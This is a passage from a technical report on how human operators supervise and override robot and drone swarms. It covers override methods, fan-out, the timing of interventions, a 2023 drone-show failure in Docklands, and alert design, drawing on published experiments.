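Ej and Ei are the emergency scores of robots j and i, d is the distance between them, and h is how much that distance has just grown. If robot j has the higher emergency score, robot i receives a positive reward for moving away from it and a negative one for moving closer. Closer robots have more weight in the reward. λ sets the weight of safety relative to reaching the destination.

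He and colleagues tested the method with three learning algorithms and three hazards. The averages across the algorithms are as follows:

| Hazard | Time in danger, without and with the method | Robots that succeed, without and with the method |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden obstacle | 50% and 18% | 24% and 64% |
| Turbulence | 51% and 23% | 97% and 74% |
| Strong wind | 21% and 18% | 76% and 81% |

The method helped most with the hidden obstacle. In one set of runs, only the first two robots hit it, and the rest steered around it without sensing it. Without the method, every robot ran into it repeatedly. A simpler approach, which penalised robots for each dangerous step, did less well because the penalty carried no information about where the unseen obstacle was. The wind results varied, and with one algorithm the time in danger rose from 12 to 16 per cent.

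These tests used a flat, simplified simulation without people. The warning also came only after a robot got into trouble, which is acceptable with a wall but not with a pedestrian. Around people, the warning has to come from a camera or a vest before anyone is hit, and the protective distance has to apply even if no warning arrives.

A badly designed warning can also halt robots that are outside the protective distance. At 0.2 robots per square metre, a warning with a range of 10 metres reaches about 63 robots. If all of them halt, that is 35 times as many as the protective distance requires. The warning should therefore include the hazard's location and an expiry time, so that only robots close to the person need to slow down or halt and the others can change their routes.

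### Why drones avoid instead of halting

A ground robot can stop and wait with little drawback, but a hovering drone drains its battery and blocks the drones behind it. A fixed-wing drone falls if it stops moving forward. Drones therefore usually steer around obstacles rather than stop. Escaida Navarro and colleagues note that drones' sensing has to work over longer distances and at higher speeds than that of robot arms.

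At high speed, swerving also takes less room than braking. A drone flying at 10 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If it instead accelerates sideways at the same rate, it moves 2 metres to the side in 0.9 seconds while flying about 9 metres forward. At 20 metres per second, it needs 40 metres to stop but only about 18 to move 2 metres aside, because braking distance grows with the square of speed while swerving distance grows in proportion to speed.

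Two drones that meet head-on have to swerve to different sides. A shared rule, such as both turning right, lets them do this without exchanging messages. In a dense swarm, the swerve may still spread from neighbour to neighbour, as a halt can. Spacing the drones farther apart or flying them at different heights makes this less likely.

A swarm that avoids every hazard may not finish its work. In a simulated turbulence test by He and colleagues, more drones failed to reach their destination with the method because they often tried to avoid the rough air instead of flying through it.

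Hovering over people is a poor response because the drone might fall. If its motors fail while it is flying at 10 metres per second, 50 metres up, it lands about 32 metres further on, ignoring air resistance. When it detects someone ahead, it should move to one side and then hover there if it needs to pause.

The search drones cannot always keep away from people, since their job is to find them and drop rafts beside them. They can come close safely only by flying slowly and low. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a 2-metre allowance for position errors, the protective distance is about 16 metres at 10 metres per second but 2.7 metres at 1 metre per second. A drone delivering a raft could therefore approach from the side at walking pace, release the raft about 3 metres from the person, and back away before climbing.

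## Overriding part of a swarm while the rest keeps working

An override lets a conductor redirect part of a swarm, such as the forty drones in a helicopter's path, while the other 960 keep searching. But the 960 react to what the forty do, and their reaction depends partly on how she sends the order.

### Five ways to steer

A conductor can redirect running units in five ways, some of which she can combine.

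| Method | What the conductor sends | How it spreads | Units she does not address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | An order to chosen units | Directly to those units | Keep their task but react to neighbours that move |
| Beacon | A place, a range and an instruction | Each unit applies it on entering the range | Carry on until they enter the range |
| Behaviour switch | The name of a stored behaviour | By broadcast, or from a few units to their neighbours | May follow if enough neighbours change |
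| Parameter change | A new value for a number in the units' rules | Usually by broadcast | Keep the old value |
| Leader | A speed and direction for one or a few units | From neighbour to neighbour | Follow the leader directly or through others |

Selected units stay selected as they move, so the conductor can give the same group another order later. She has to know where the units are when she selects them, but not when she broadcasts a beacon, which keeps working until she removes it.

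A conductor who changes a swarm's settings for a few minutes can't count on restoring its earlier behaviour by restoring the old values. In *Human-Swarm Interactions Based on Managing Attractors*, Brown, Kerman and Goodrich simulated 100 units that move like fixed-wing drones. Depending on their settings, the units form either a flock, which travels, or a ring, which circles one spot. Each unit aligns its heading with neighbours inside a certain radius. When the researchers increased this radius, the ring turned into a flock. When they reduced it again, the flock stayed a flock until the radius reached zero, and then the units circled in both directions at once.

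Brown and colleagues could also switch the swarm from one formation to the other by steering only some of the units. Pulling units towards a distant point stretched the ring into a long flock, but it usually became a ring again when the pull ended. Changing the units' headings instead produced a flock that held together afterwards.

Li, Nam and colleagues write in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms* that switching behaviours gives the operator the most flexibility but is hard to do well. They asked 21 participants to steer ten simulated robots past obstacles by planning a whole sequence of behaviours in advance, with a duration for each. Eleven participants could use software that found the best behaviours for the durations they entered. They used it for only about a quarter of their sequences, and they neither completed more maps nor found significantly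 shorter routes than the other ten. Li and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to switch behaviours live, although the timing of each switch then matters too.

### Selection against beacons

*Human-Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, 2013) compared selection with beacons in an experiment with 32 participants, mostly students. Each participant used one of the two methods to steer between 50 and 200 simulated robots. After 25 minutes of training, they completed seven five-minute missions on maps that ranged from an open field to a cluttered building.

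In each mission, people with information to share appeared at random places. The robots had to find them, stay close enough to collect the information, and relay it to a base station. Information gradually lost its value while no robot was collecting it. Both groups of participants could choose from the same seven behaviours for the robots, including stopping, spreading out, coming to a point and leaving it.

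The researchers also ran a simple autonomous swarm, whose robots wandered at random, approached anyone they detected, and stayed until they had collected everything. The average scores with 100 robots were as follows:

| | All maps | Maps with obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 779 | 719 |
| Beacons | 627 | 590 |
| Simple autonomous swarm | 847 | 695 |

The autonomous swarm's lead came from the open map. Even robots that only wandered, as they would without orders from the operator, collected 64 per cent of the available information there. Participants collected 49 per cent with selection and 38 per cent with beacons, so they would have collected more by giving no orders.

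Obstacles reduced the simple swarm's performance much more than the participants'. On the three most complex maps, the participants did not perform significantly differently from either simple swarm. A more capable swarm, whose robots repelled one another and moved towards people they detected, beat the participants' averages on every map.

The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because the researchers wrote the autonomous programs for this exact task. Kolling and colleagues point out that real missions can change unexpectedly, and that a person may still have to decide whether the robots have found what they are looking for. But the result is a good reason to override as few units as possible when the swarm is already doing its job.

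Beacons made it harder to override only part of the swarm. A beacon instruction affected 30 robots on average, compared with 10 for a selection. Participants gave fewer instructions with beacons, 39 per mission instead of 56, but caused more than twice as many changes of behaviour, partly because other robots moved into range. Participants whose beacon instructions affected more robots tended to score lower, while with selection the number of robots per instruction had no clear effect on the score.

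### Which method scales better

Two versions of the paper on this experiment describe its scaling results differently. Kolling, Nunnally and Lewis (2012) wrote in the abstract of *Towards Human Control of Robot Swarms* that the results indicate that beacons could scale to larger swarms. The abstract of the 2013 version states that selection scales better.

Both versions report the same scores. The researchers gave the robots in larger swarms weaker sensors and radios, so that every swarm had about the same overall capability. The simple autonomous swarm did equally well at every size, which suggests that any decline in the participants' scores came from the difficulty of commanding more robots. In a straight-line fit, the score fell by 0.81 points for each additional robot with selection and by 1.47 points with beacons. Both lines start at about 690 points for 50 robots and fall to about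 571 with selection and 466 with beacons at 200 robots.

The argument for beacons is that they may require less work from operators. With 200 robots, giving more orders correlated strongly with higher scores when participants used selection (0.79) but barely when they used beacons (0.09). Kolling, Nunnally and Lewis conjecture that operators with more training could therefore control very large swarms by placing beacons well, without constant activity. The 2013 version instead concludes from the same figures that beacon users could not make up for their lower scores by working harder. Each correlation comes from only about 16 missions.

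Selection scaled better in this experiment, as the 2012 paper acknowledges in its conclusion. That finding is tentative, because a combined analysis found no significant interaction between control method and number of robots. The results do not settle which method would work better for 1,000 drones. Beacons may well become more useful as swarms grow, because an operator who has to select small groups will eventually run out of time, but this needs testing with trained operators.

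### Leaders that neighbours recognise

Suppose the conductor steers one drone as a leader and turns it 90 degrees to the right. If its neighbours recognise it as the leader, they copy its new heading, and then their own neighbours copy them. If they don't recognise it, each neighbour only turns towards the average heading of the drones around it. For a drone that sees the leader and six others still flying straight ahead, that average shifts by less than 10 degrees.

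In *Human Control of Leader-Based Swarms* (2013), Walker, Amraii and colleagues call the copying method "flooding" and the averaging method "consensus". Operators in their experiment moved a swarm between goal points significantly better with flooding. Consensus kept the swarm more connected and cohesive, and had some advantages at lower speeds.

Consensus ought to cope with sensing errors better than copying a heading from drone to drone. If each drone misreads a neighbour's heading by about 5 degrees, and the errors are independent, a heading copied nine times is typically off by 5 × √9 = 15 degrees. A drone that averages seven readings reduces the error to 5/√7, or about 2 degrees.

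The measured effect of sensing error is smaller. In simulations reported in *Explicit vs. Tacit Leadership in Influencing the Behavior of Swarms* (Amraii, Walker and colleagues, 2014), consensus tolerated noise slightly better but took much longer to bring the swarm into line. When people steered, errors reduced performance equally under both methods. *Control of swarms with multiple leader agents* (2014) found that errors hurt recognised leaders more, but those leaders still performed better overall. Sensing error may narrow the advantage of recognisable leaders, but none of these experiments found that it reversed the overall result.

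Several leaders can shorten the chain of copies. In *Human Control of Robot Swarms with Dynamic Leaders* (2014), Walker, Amraii and colleagues had software choose leaders during the run so that no robot was more than a set number of hops from one. Operators reached far fewer goals when the limit rose from one hop to two, but raising it to three made no significant difference. A designer who cannot keep a leader within one hop of every robot may therefore lose little by allowing three hops instead of two, which requires fewer leaders.

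Flooding works poorly for a partial override because the leader's heading spreads to every unit in contact. A leader meant for forty drones could end up leading all 1,000. To prevent this, the order would have to list the drones that should follow, or the conductor would have to split the group first. Kolling and colleagues describe earlier research in which operators could divide a flock by steering a simulated predator, while leaders were better at moving a flock that stayed together.

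Recognised leaders also give faults a way to spread, since the swarm may follow a broken or captured leader just as readily as a working one. Brown and colleagues tested a safeguard called a quorum, in which a unit gives priority to leaders only when it detects more than Q of them nearby. With Q set to 2, one or two faulty leaders get no priority, but the conductor also needs at least three leaders close together to get it. With Q at zero, the number of leaders needed to switch the swarm's formation stayed roughly constant as the swarm grew from 100 units to 400, but it rose rapidly when the other units could not recognise leaders. These were simulations with an idealised operator, so they don't show how well a person would manage the trade-off.

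### Sharing control with the swarm

So far, the conductor's order has mostly replaced a unit's own choice. In shared control, the unit combines the two. Barclay and Jerath (2024), in *Human-Guided Swarms*, do this with a simple sum:

d′ = d + αu

Here d is the direction a drone would choose by its own flocking rules, u is the operator's input, and d′ is the direction it takes. The gain α sets how much control the operator takes from the swarm. If d points north and u points east, each with length 1, the drone flies north at α = 0, north-east at α = 1, and almost due east at α = 5. A supervisor used hand-held controllers to guide 16 simulated drones through a narrow canyon that the swarm could not get through alone.

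Barclay and Jerath gave every drone the same gain but note that it could vary between drones. To override part of the swarm, the conductor could give 40 drones a high gain and leave the other 960 at zero. The 960 would still respond to the 40 as neighbours.

Popović, Schlafly and colleagues, in *Measuring Human-Robot Team Benefits Under Time Pressure in a Virtual Reality Testbed*, tested shared control on people who had other things to do. Sixteen participants walked through a virtual city, collecting treasure while adversaries chased them. Three drones searched the streets and marked anyone they found on a small map. Participants received one point for each treasure and three for each life they had left after five minutes. They played with no drones and under four kinds of control:

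- Waypoint control: the participant draws a path for each drone.
- User coverage: the participant shades areas on a tablet, and the drones divide the search among themselves.
- Autonomous coverage: the drones search the participant's blind spots and the areas around people they have detected.
- Shared coverage: the drones give equal weight to the shaded areas and their own priorities.

Participants gave significantly fewer commands with shared coverage than with user coverage or waypoints. Waypoint control was at a slight disadvantage in this count because it required three commands before the game began, one for each drone.

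Fewer commands did not mean higher scores for everyone. The eight experienced participants, who had each played at least 1,000 hours of video games, scored modestly higher with shared coverage, but the effect of the control method on their scores was only marginally significant. The eight novices scored highest when the drones were fully autonomous, but only the difference between autonomous and waypoint control was significant. Even that is weak evidence, because the control method had no significant overall effect on novices' scores. Popović and colleagues do not know how much novices would improve with practice. The study also provides little evidence about large swarms because it used only three drones, although one shaded area could direct any number of drones, while more drones need more waypoint commands.

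Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, favour shared control because an operator with complete control can ruin the mission with one mistake, whereas a swarm can lose units and keep working. They simulated 100 robots that choose a new base in the way honeybees choose a nest. In two of ten environments, about 70 per cent of the robots settled on an inferior site because the best one was farther away, near traps and obstacles. An operator who knew about the better site could have helped, but a misinformed one could have led the robots away from a good choice.

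Their design therefore limits the operator's influence. She can place virtual attractors and repellents, but each robot has some chance of ignoring them, they expire after a while, and she has to wait before placing another. If she gets distracted, the robots eventually return to their own search. Crandall and colleagues expect that giving the operator more influence will make a swarm less tolerant of faults. They sketched possible forms of this trade-off but had not yet measured it or tested the design with users.

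These limits make sense for advice, such as a hint that the east bank is worth searching, but they are dangerous for an order to keep away from a helicopter, because every drone has to follow that order until the conductor lifts it. A swarm needs both kinds of command, and the conductor's screen should clearly show which kind she is sending.

### Pulling ten robots off a search

Suppose 100 ground robots are each searching one hectare of collapsed buildings. The conductor learns that gas is leaking in a ten-hectare strip, where a spark from a motor could cause an explosion. She selects the ten robots there and sends them to a car park outside the search area. The strip is now empty on her screen, but the other 90 robots may soon move into it.

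One reason is that once the ten robots are out of radio range, their neighbours may classify them as failed and take over their hectares, as the drones might during an ordered silence.

The rules for spreading out can have the same effect without any fault detection. In the version Kolling and colleagues gave their operators, each robot covers the region closer to it than to any other robot, and moves towards the centre of that region. Once the ten robots have gone, the regions next to the strip grow to include it, and their centres shift towards the gas. If the remaining 90 robots end up evenly spaced over the 100 hectares, each covers about 1.11 hectares, and about nine are in the strip.

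Robots that repel one another also drift into a gap. When a robot is halfway between two neighbours, they push it equally in opposite directions. If the neighbour nearer the strip leaves, the other pushes the robot towards the strip.

The conductor can in principle prevent all this by marking the ten robots as reassigned. The mark means that these robots are working normally and have left on her orders, so the others should not take over their hectares. Each of the other 90 must also continue to calculate its region, or the pushes from its neighbours, as if the ten were still at their old positions. Every region then stays at one hectare, and nothing prompts the 90 to move.

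The mark should reach the neighbours before the ten robots leave. If a robot counts as broken after three seconds of silence and the mark takes five seconds to arrive, the neighbours may already have begun taking over. The orchestrator also has to store the mark and give it to robots that return later from charging or repair, because they would otherwise detect an unsearched strip with no robots in it.

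The swarm must still respond to real faults. If an eleventh robot breaks down outside the strip, its neighbours should take over its hectare as usual. If one of the reassigned robots breaks down in the car park, the mark should not hide the failure. The software therefore needs to record each robot's health separately from its assignment.

Sometimes the conductor wants the other robots to refill the gap. If she had moved the ten robots because another site needed them more, the strip would still need searching, and the other 90 could spread out over it, each covering about 11 per cent more ground. Her order therefore has to specify whether she is only moving the robots or also closing the area they leave.

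A "leave" beacon over the strip would be a useful second barrier, since it turns back robots that never received the mark. On its own, it might leave robots moving back and forth at the edge, because the rule for spreading out draws them in and the beacon sends them away. Robots must also be unable to ignore the beacon. If each of nine approaching robots had a 10 per cent chance of disregarding it, the chance that at least one entered the gas would be 61 per cent.

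Before moving the ten robots, the orchestrator should check whether they relay messages for other robots. In the simulation by Kolling and colleagues, robots could not make a move that would break a required radio link, so a withdrawal could stall until other robots had moved. Robots that lost contact with the base station disappeared from the operator's screen and wandered at random. The orchestrator may therefore have to place one or two relay robots outside the strip first.

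When engineers have shut off the gas, she cancels the mark and the beacon, and the ten robots can return to their hectares. The closure should stay in force until then, unlike an attractor in Crandall and colleagues' design, which expires by itself. The swarm also needs a rule for whose order prevails if a second operator tries to send robots into the strip while it is closed.

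## When the conductor should step in, and how many units one person can watch

While the conductor moves ten robots away from a gas leak, she has less attention for the other 90. The number of units she can supervise depends on how often they require intervention and how long each intervention takes. In a swarm, a new command can also do harm if it arrives before the units have settled after the last one.

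### Fan-out for independent robots

Fan-out is the number of units one person can supervise effectively. For robots that work independently, engineers estimate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to set it up for its next stretch of work.

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each robot works alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. While one robot works, the operator can attend to six others for 20 seconds each, then return to the first just as it needs attention again. The fan-out is 120/20 + 1 = 7.

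In practice the number is lower. If the operator needs 5 seconds to find the next robot and understand what it is doing, she can manage only five robots. Robots also rarely need help at regular intervals, so several will sometimes need her at once. If the times vary at random around the same averages, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of about 32 seconds for each of seven robots, even though she is idle for nearly a fifth of the time.

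Nobody could supervise 1,000 search drones in this way. At 20 seconds each, the conductor would take about five and a half hours to get back to the first drone, and the drones can fly for only about half an hour.

Sycara's (2016) conference slides present fan-out as a measure for robots that operate independently. When units depend on one another, helping one may create work elsewhere. Suppose half of all interventions disturb a neighbour enough that it needs help too. Each original problem then takes two interventions on average, or 40 seconds, and the fan-out falls from 7 to 4. If every intervention creates at least one more, the operator never catches up.

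Dependence between units can also help the conductor, since one command may direct the whole swarm. But a conductor who can redirect 1,000 drones at once may still be unable to deal with twenty that have strayed, so a single fan-out figure (the number of units one person can manage) cannot describe both tasks.

### Why waiting can help a swarm

The formula also assumes that a robot does worse the longer the operator neglects it. Some swarms instead do better when the operator waits between commands, a property called neglect benevolence.

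Suppose a flock of drones flies at 10 metres per second, and its left and right halves are 20 metres apart. Because of compass errors, the left half steers 20 degrees too far left after every turn command, and the right half 20 degrees too far right. The halves initially separate at 6.8 metres per second, but the drones average their headings with their neighbours', which halves the disagreement every two seconds. If the conductor leaves them alone, the gap grows by about 20 metres, to 40. The drones can detect one another up to 60 metres away, so they stay in contact and can close the gap again.

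If she instead gives a new turn command every two seconds, each command restores the full disagreement, and the gap grows by about 10 metres each time. After four commands and eight seconds, the halves are 60 metres apart and lose contact, leaving her with two flocks.

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues looked for this effect in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012). Each of 21 participants guided 40 simulated robots around a square field, 100 metres wide, to find 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm found little. Participants could stop the robots, give them all a heading, or switch on rules that kept them from getting too close together or too far apart. Each robot misread the heading by a random amount, then averaged its heading with its neighbours' every two seconds.

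Every participant did the task three times: with no delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be. With the delay, participants saw a command take effect 20 seconds after giving it.

| Average per mission | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
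| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Connectivity here is calculated from the links between robots. It is zero if the swarm has split and generally rises as the robots gain links. Participants with a delay gave fewer commands, and their swarms held together better. Walker and colleagues call the results "considerable support for neglect benevolence".

The data don't fully support that conclusion. Participants with a delay and no predictive display found significantly fewer targets than those without a delay, even though waiting is supposed to improve performance. The delay made people wait and also gave them old information, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A better test would make people wait while they watch the robots live. The predictive display comes closest to this. With it, participants found nearly as many targets as without a delay, using about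 a third fewer commands.

The right moment also depended on what each participant wanted. Those who often switched on the spacing rules kept the swarm better connected, but it strayed further from the heading they had ordered. Those who rarely used them got more agreement on the heading but swept less ground. Both groups found similar numbers of targets.

### Calculating the best moment

*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) formally defines neglect benevolence, proves that it exists for a class of linear systems, and provides an algorithm for finding the best time to give a command. In a linear system, the rate of change is a weighted sum of the system's current values and the operator's input.

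Suppose performance means how quickly the swarm reaches a new goal, and let T(w) be the total time it takes if the operator waits w seconds before giving the command. Neglect benevolence exists if T(w) < T(0) for some w > 0. The optimal input time is the w that makes T(w) smallest.

Suppose some drones are setting off towards a point 100 metres away. Each drone's speed, in metres per second, is a tenth of its remaining distance in metres, so it starts at 10 metres per second and slows as it approaches. The conductor now wants the drones to gather at the 50-metre mark instead.

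| Wait before the new command | Total time to get within 1 metre of the new goal |
|---|---|
| None | 39 seconds |
| 6.7 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 56 seconds |

If she gives the command at once, the drones start at only 5 metres per second and then slow down. If she waits, their original, more distant goal makes them fly faster, and after 6.7 seconds they are 1 metre short of the new goal. If she waits much longer, they overshoot it and have to come back. The example ignores the time drones need to brake. The advantage of waiting also depends entirely on the rule that sets their speed, since drones flying at a constant speed would gain nothing from it. Designers may therefore be able to remove the need for careful timing by changing how the units move.

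Nagavalli and colleagues argue that people have limited ability to judge the best moment and that software could calculate it for them. In a later experiment, however, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found that participants could learn to approximate the optimal timing for commands that changed a swarm's shape (*Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*). Displays helped if they showed the quantities on which the robots were still reaching agreement. A conductor's screen could, for example, show how much the drones' headings differ as well as where the drones are.

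### A stop should not wait

These results apply to steering and don't justify delaying a stop when harm is imminent. In 6.7 seconds, a drone at 10 metres per second flies 67 metres, which may take it into the helicopter. Keeping the flock together is useful only when it is travelling to a destination, and the conductor can gather the drones again after the danger has passed. Software that holds back steering commands until the best moment must let a stop command through immediately.

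The conductor will often be unsure whether harm is coming. If a collision would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary pause, she should pause the drones as soon as the chance of a collision exceeds 1 per cent. Waiting for certainty would make sense only if pausing were about as bad as the accident.

### Stepping in too early

People can intervene too soon even when supervising a single robot. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. In each tunnel, a participant could step in once by giving the robot a new point to drive to. The trial then ended, and the researchers ran the simulation forward to see how much ground the robot would cover.

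Novices stepped in significantly earlier than people with more experience. They tended to react as soon as the robot stalled or hit a wall, while experts gave it time to free itself. One participant with intermediate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved the problem in that time. The robot covered more ground after interventions by experts and intermediates than it did alone, but novices' interventions made no significant difference. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help.

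Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their skill. Among the 19 who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, experts 6.8 and intermediates 4.2.

There were only five experts. The statistical tests also appear to treat the 108 interventions as coming from 108 different people rather than four each from 27, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are. Intervening early in these tunnels could waste only time and ground, so the experts' patience is a good model for steering but not for preventing a collision.

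Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, tested real robots in 16 missions adapted from the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which robot teams search underground spaces for objects such as backpacks and mannequins. Four missions were earlier runs in caves. In the other 12, two expert operators each supervised three or four ground robots on an outdoor course for half an hour at a time. The operator could direct the robots in half of these missions and only checked what they found in the other half.

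The teams found 90 of 96 objects when the operator could direct the robots and 81 when the robots explored alone. Most of the difference came from one pair of missions, in which an added obstacle had narrowed a passage. The robots got stuck there without help and found 7 objects, while the team with an active operator found 14. In two of the six pairs, both teams found all or nearly all of the 16 objects. The operator therefore made little difference except where the robots got stuck.

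Directing the robots also made the operators slower at checking finds. When they only checked finds, they looked at a robot's report after 68 seconds on average and submitted it 31 seconds later. When they also directed the robots, these times rose to 103 and 101 seconds. They hadn't been told to be quick, but the difference shows that even an expert with four robots may have little attention to spare. They also rated mental demand and effort as significantly higher when they directed the robots.

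### One commander and 100 robots

One person has nevertheless supervised far larger groups. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers yes, based on a DARPA field exercise at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021. One commander at a time, wearing a virtual-reality headset, directed ground robots and drones through a mock town. The robots searched buildings for coded tags that stood for people, bombs and information.

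The commander made decisions about buildings and groups of robots and did not have to steer each robot, so the number of decisions did not grow in proportion to the number of robots. The team had prepared a mission plan, which the commander could start in whole or in part. The commander could also order a "tactic", such as surveying the outside of a building. Software then picked nearby robots with the right cameras, and the robots planned their own routes. When a drone's battery ran low, another could take over automatically.

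Adams and colleagues continuously estimated the commanders' workload by measuring their mental, spoken, auditory and physical effort and modelling their visual effort. Of 12,181 estimates, 3.2 per cent exceeded the overload threshold, or about two minutes in every hour if the estimates were evenly spaced. Adams told Mobility Engineering Technology, in *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, that the commanders crossed the threshold frequently, but only for a few minutes at a time, and still completed their missions.

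This result is striking because earlier research had found that an operator's workload rises with the number of ground robots, often hurting performance. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that drones meet fewer physical barriers, such as kerbs, than ground robots do. However, the evidence comes from only two commanders, both trained members of the team that built the system. It shows that they could complete missions, but not how quickly they would have noticed and stopped one dangerous robot. The minutes when they were overloaded matter most for judging that, because overload is likely when several things go wrong together.

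The number of units per person varies widely with what the person has to do:

| Setting | People and units | What the people did |
|---|---|---|
| Search missions, Robinson and colleagues | 1 operator, 3 or 4 robots | Directed robots and checked their finds |
| Simulated relief work, *HECTOR* | 1 operator, 80 robots | Added or cancelled missions, changed priorities and reassigned robots |
| Mock town, Adams and colleagues | 1 commander, 100 robots | Started planned missions and ordered tactics |
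| Docklands light show, ATSB | 1 pilot and 1 copilot, 500 drones | Started a fixed programme and watched for errors |

The figures in the table count only the people at the controls. In the search missions, a safety observer with an emergency stop also followed each robot, so there was more than one person per robot. At Docklands, a support crew watched for people entering the exclusion zone. A high ratio of units to operators may therefore mean that the units need few decisions, or that other people do part of the supervision, but it does not show that one person could rescue all the units at once.

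### What the Docklands pilot could see

The Docklands show in July 2023 had the most drones per person, and its pilot had about a minute to prevent the loss of 427 of them. According to the ATSB, the pilot did not know that the ground computer displayed the wind speed affecting the drones. The software gave no alert when the wind exceeded the drones' limit of 15.6 knots (29 kilometres per hour). Before launch, the crew had measured up to 14 knots with a handheld instrument. The pilot remarked that these were only ground-level readings, but launched without testing the wind higher up.

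Fifteen seconds after the first drones took off, the computer listed 45 as out of position. Thirty seconds later it listed 123, about a quarter of the swarm. The drones were still stacked above the launch site, but the programme then automatically began moving them towards the harbour, where the wind was stronger. Another 32 seconds passed before the pilot first tried to make them hold position, and by then more than half had errors. The command reached the connected drones about 68 seconds after the first errors appeared.

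The best time to intervene was probably before the swarm left the launch site. The wind there already exceeded the limit, though by less than over the harbour. The programme could have required the pilot to confirm before it continued, and landed the drones if the pilot didn't. A rule to halt the sequence when more than 5 per cent of the drones were out of position would have stopped it at the first 45 errors, half a minute before the move. The operator has since added several points in the launch sequence where the crew must decide whether to continue.

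The pilot was also overloaded before the launch. One member of the support crew was late, and the pilot was repeatedly interrupted by jobs the copilot normally handled, including briefings and questions from the client. A boat's mast stood in the drones' way, so the pilot had to move the show with an unfamiliar software function and spent eight minutes trying to reach a colleague who could explain it. The ATSB concluded that the workload had affected the pilot's decision-making and that the pilot was probably under pressure to go ahead.

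The company now has two approved pilots at every show, tests the wind with single drones, and keeps other people from interrupting the crew at critical times. The manufacturer told investigators that an active wind alert was technically possible and it was considering one. The ATSB formally recommended that the manufacturer add the alert. These changes would help more than telling pilots to watch the screen carefully, since the Docklands pilot had no reason to look for a figure they did not know was there.

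### Trust and fading attention

A system that usually works can make its supervisor less ready to step in. The two operators in the search missions said watching the robots explore on their own had increased their trust and made them less likely to intervene in future. One decided to "just leave them be" unless there was a clear reason not to.

This was sensible for exploration. The same operator recalled an earlier cave run in which people took over from the robots and caused them to roll over. But the six missions without an active operator included three safety-related events, in which robots fell, caught on equipment or pulled at a fence. The operators also said they did not always understand the robots' behaviour, even when the results were good. An operator who trusts a robot to find its way should still have separate evidence that it can avoid damage.

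A clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If a conductor has watched 100 flights without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be 3 per cent per flight. A swarm with that rate has about a 1-in-20 chance of completing 100 flights without a serious failure (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

A long quiet period can also make her attention drift. The presence check described earlier, in which she presses a button every few minutes, doesn't show whether she is paying attention. The orchestrator could instead insert a simulated fault from time to time and measure how long she takes to respond. If her responses get slower, someone else should take over. The software has to reveal that a fault was simulated as soon as she responds, and she must treat every fault as real until then.

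Too many alerts are as harmful as too few. If each of 1,000 drones raises a false alarm once every ten hours, the conductor receives 100 false alarms an hour. If two real faults also occur in that hour, only about one alert in 50 is genuine. Robinson and colleagues describe a similar problem with the robots' object detectors, which had to allow many false alarms in unfamiliar surroundings. In the final of the DARPA competition, the robots' software tracked where it had detected each object, which greatly reduced how many reports the operator had to check.

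A swarm's alerts should also be grouped by cause. More than 400 of the Docklands drones had errors within about 90 seconds of take-off, most of them probably because of the wind. One message that the wind was above the limit and the drones were drifting would have been more useful than hundreds of separate errors.

### Software that chooses which unit needs attention

Software can also decide which robot the operator should look at. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, trained a model to predict which robot a person would choose to control. The person first manages four robots, few enough to watch them all. From these choices, the model learns to give each robot a score φ according to its position, health and so on. The probability that the person chooses robot i out of n is:

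P(i) = e^φᵢ / (e^φ₁ + … + e^φₙ)

If four robots have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the probabilities are about 61, 22, 8 and 8 per cent. Comparing the robots is important because a person who helps one may have wanted to help another too, so the model should not be trained to treat the other as fine. In tests with a simulated operator and 12 robots, this model picked the robot with the highest true score 79 per cent of the time. A simpler model, which treated every robot the operator had not chosen as needing no help, did so 32 per cent of the time.

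Twelve participants then managed 12 simulated robots each, steering one at a time through a video game. They scored significantly higher when the software regularly switched them to a robot it had selected than when they chose the robot themselves. In a pilot study, the software had only highlighted the robot it suggested. Users tended to find this confusing and preferred the automatic switch, perhaps because they still had to watch all 12 robots while deciding whether to follow the suggestion.

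The method has two weaknesses for a swarm. It learns the operator's habits, so if she misses a certain kind of fault with four robots, the software will miss it with 1,000. It also scores each robot separately, because Swamy and colleagues assume the robots act in separate environments. If forty drones each drift slightly, they may all get low scores, even though their combined drift is a sign of dangerous wind. The orchestrator therefore needs to check the group's pattern as well as each drone.

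Units can also request help. Most participants in the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues preferred this, especially the novices, while experienced people were more willing to step in without a request. But a drone with a faulty position sensor may not detect the fault, so requests cannot replace outside checks. The button that stops the whole swarm should stay in the same place, whichever drone the software puts on the conductor's screen.

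## How interruptions affect units that learn

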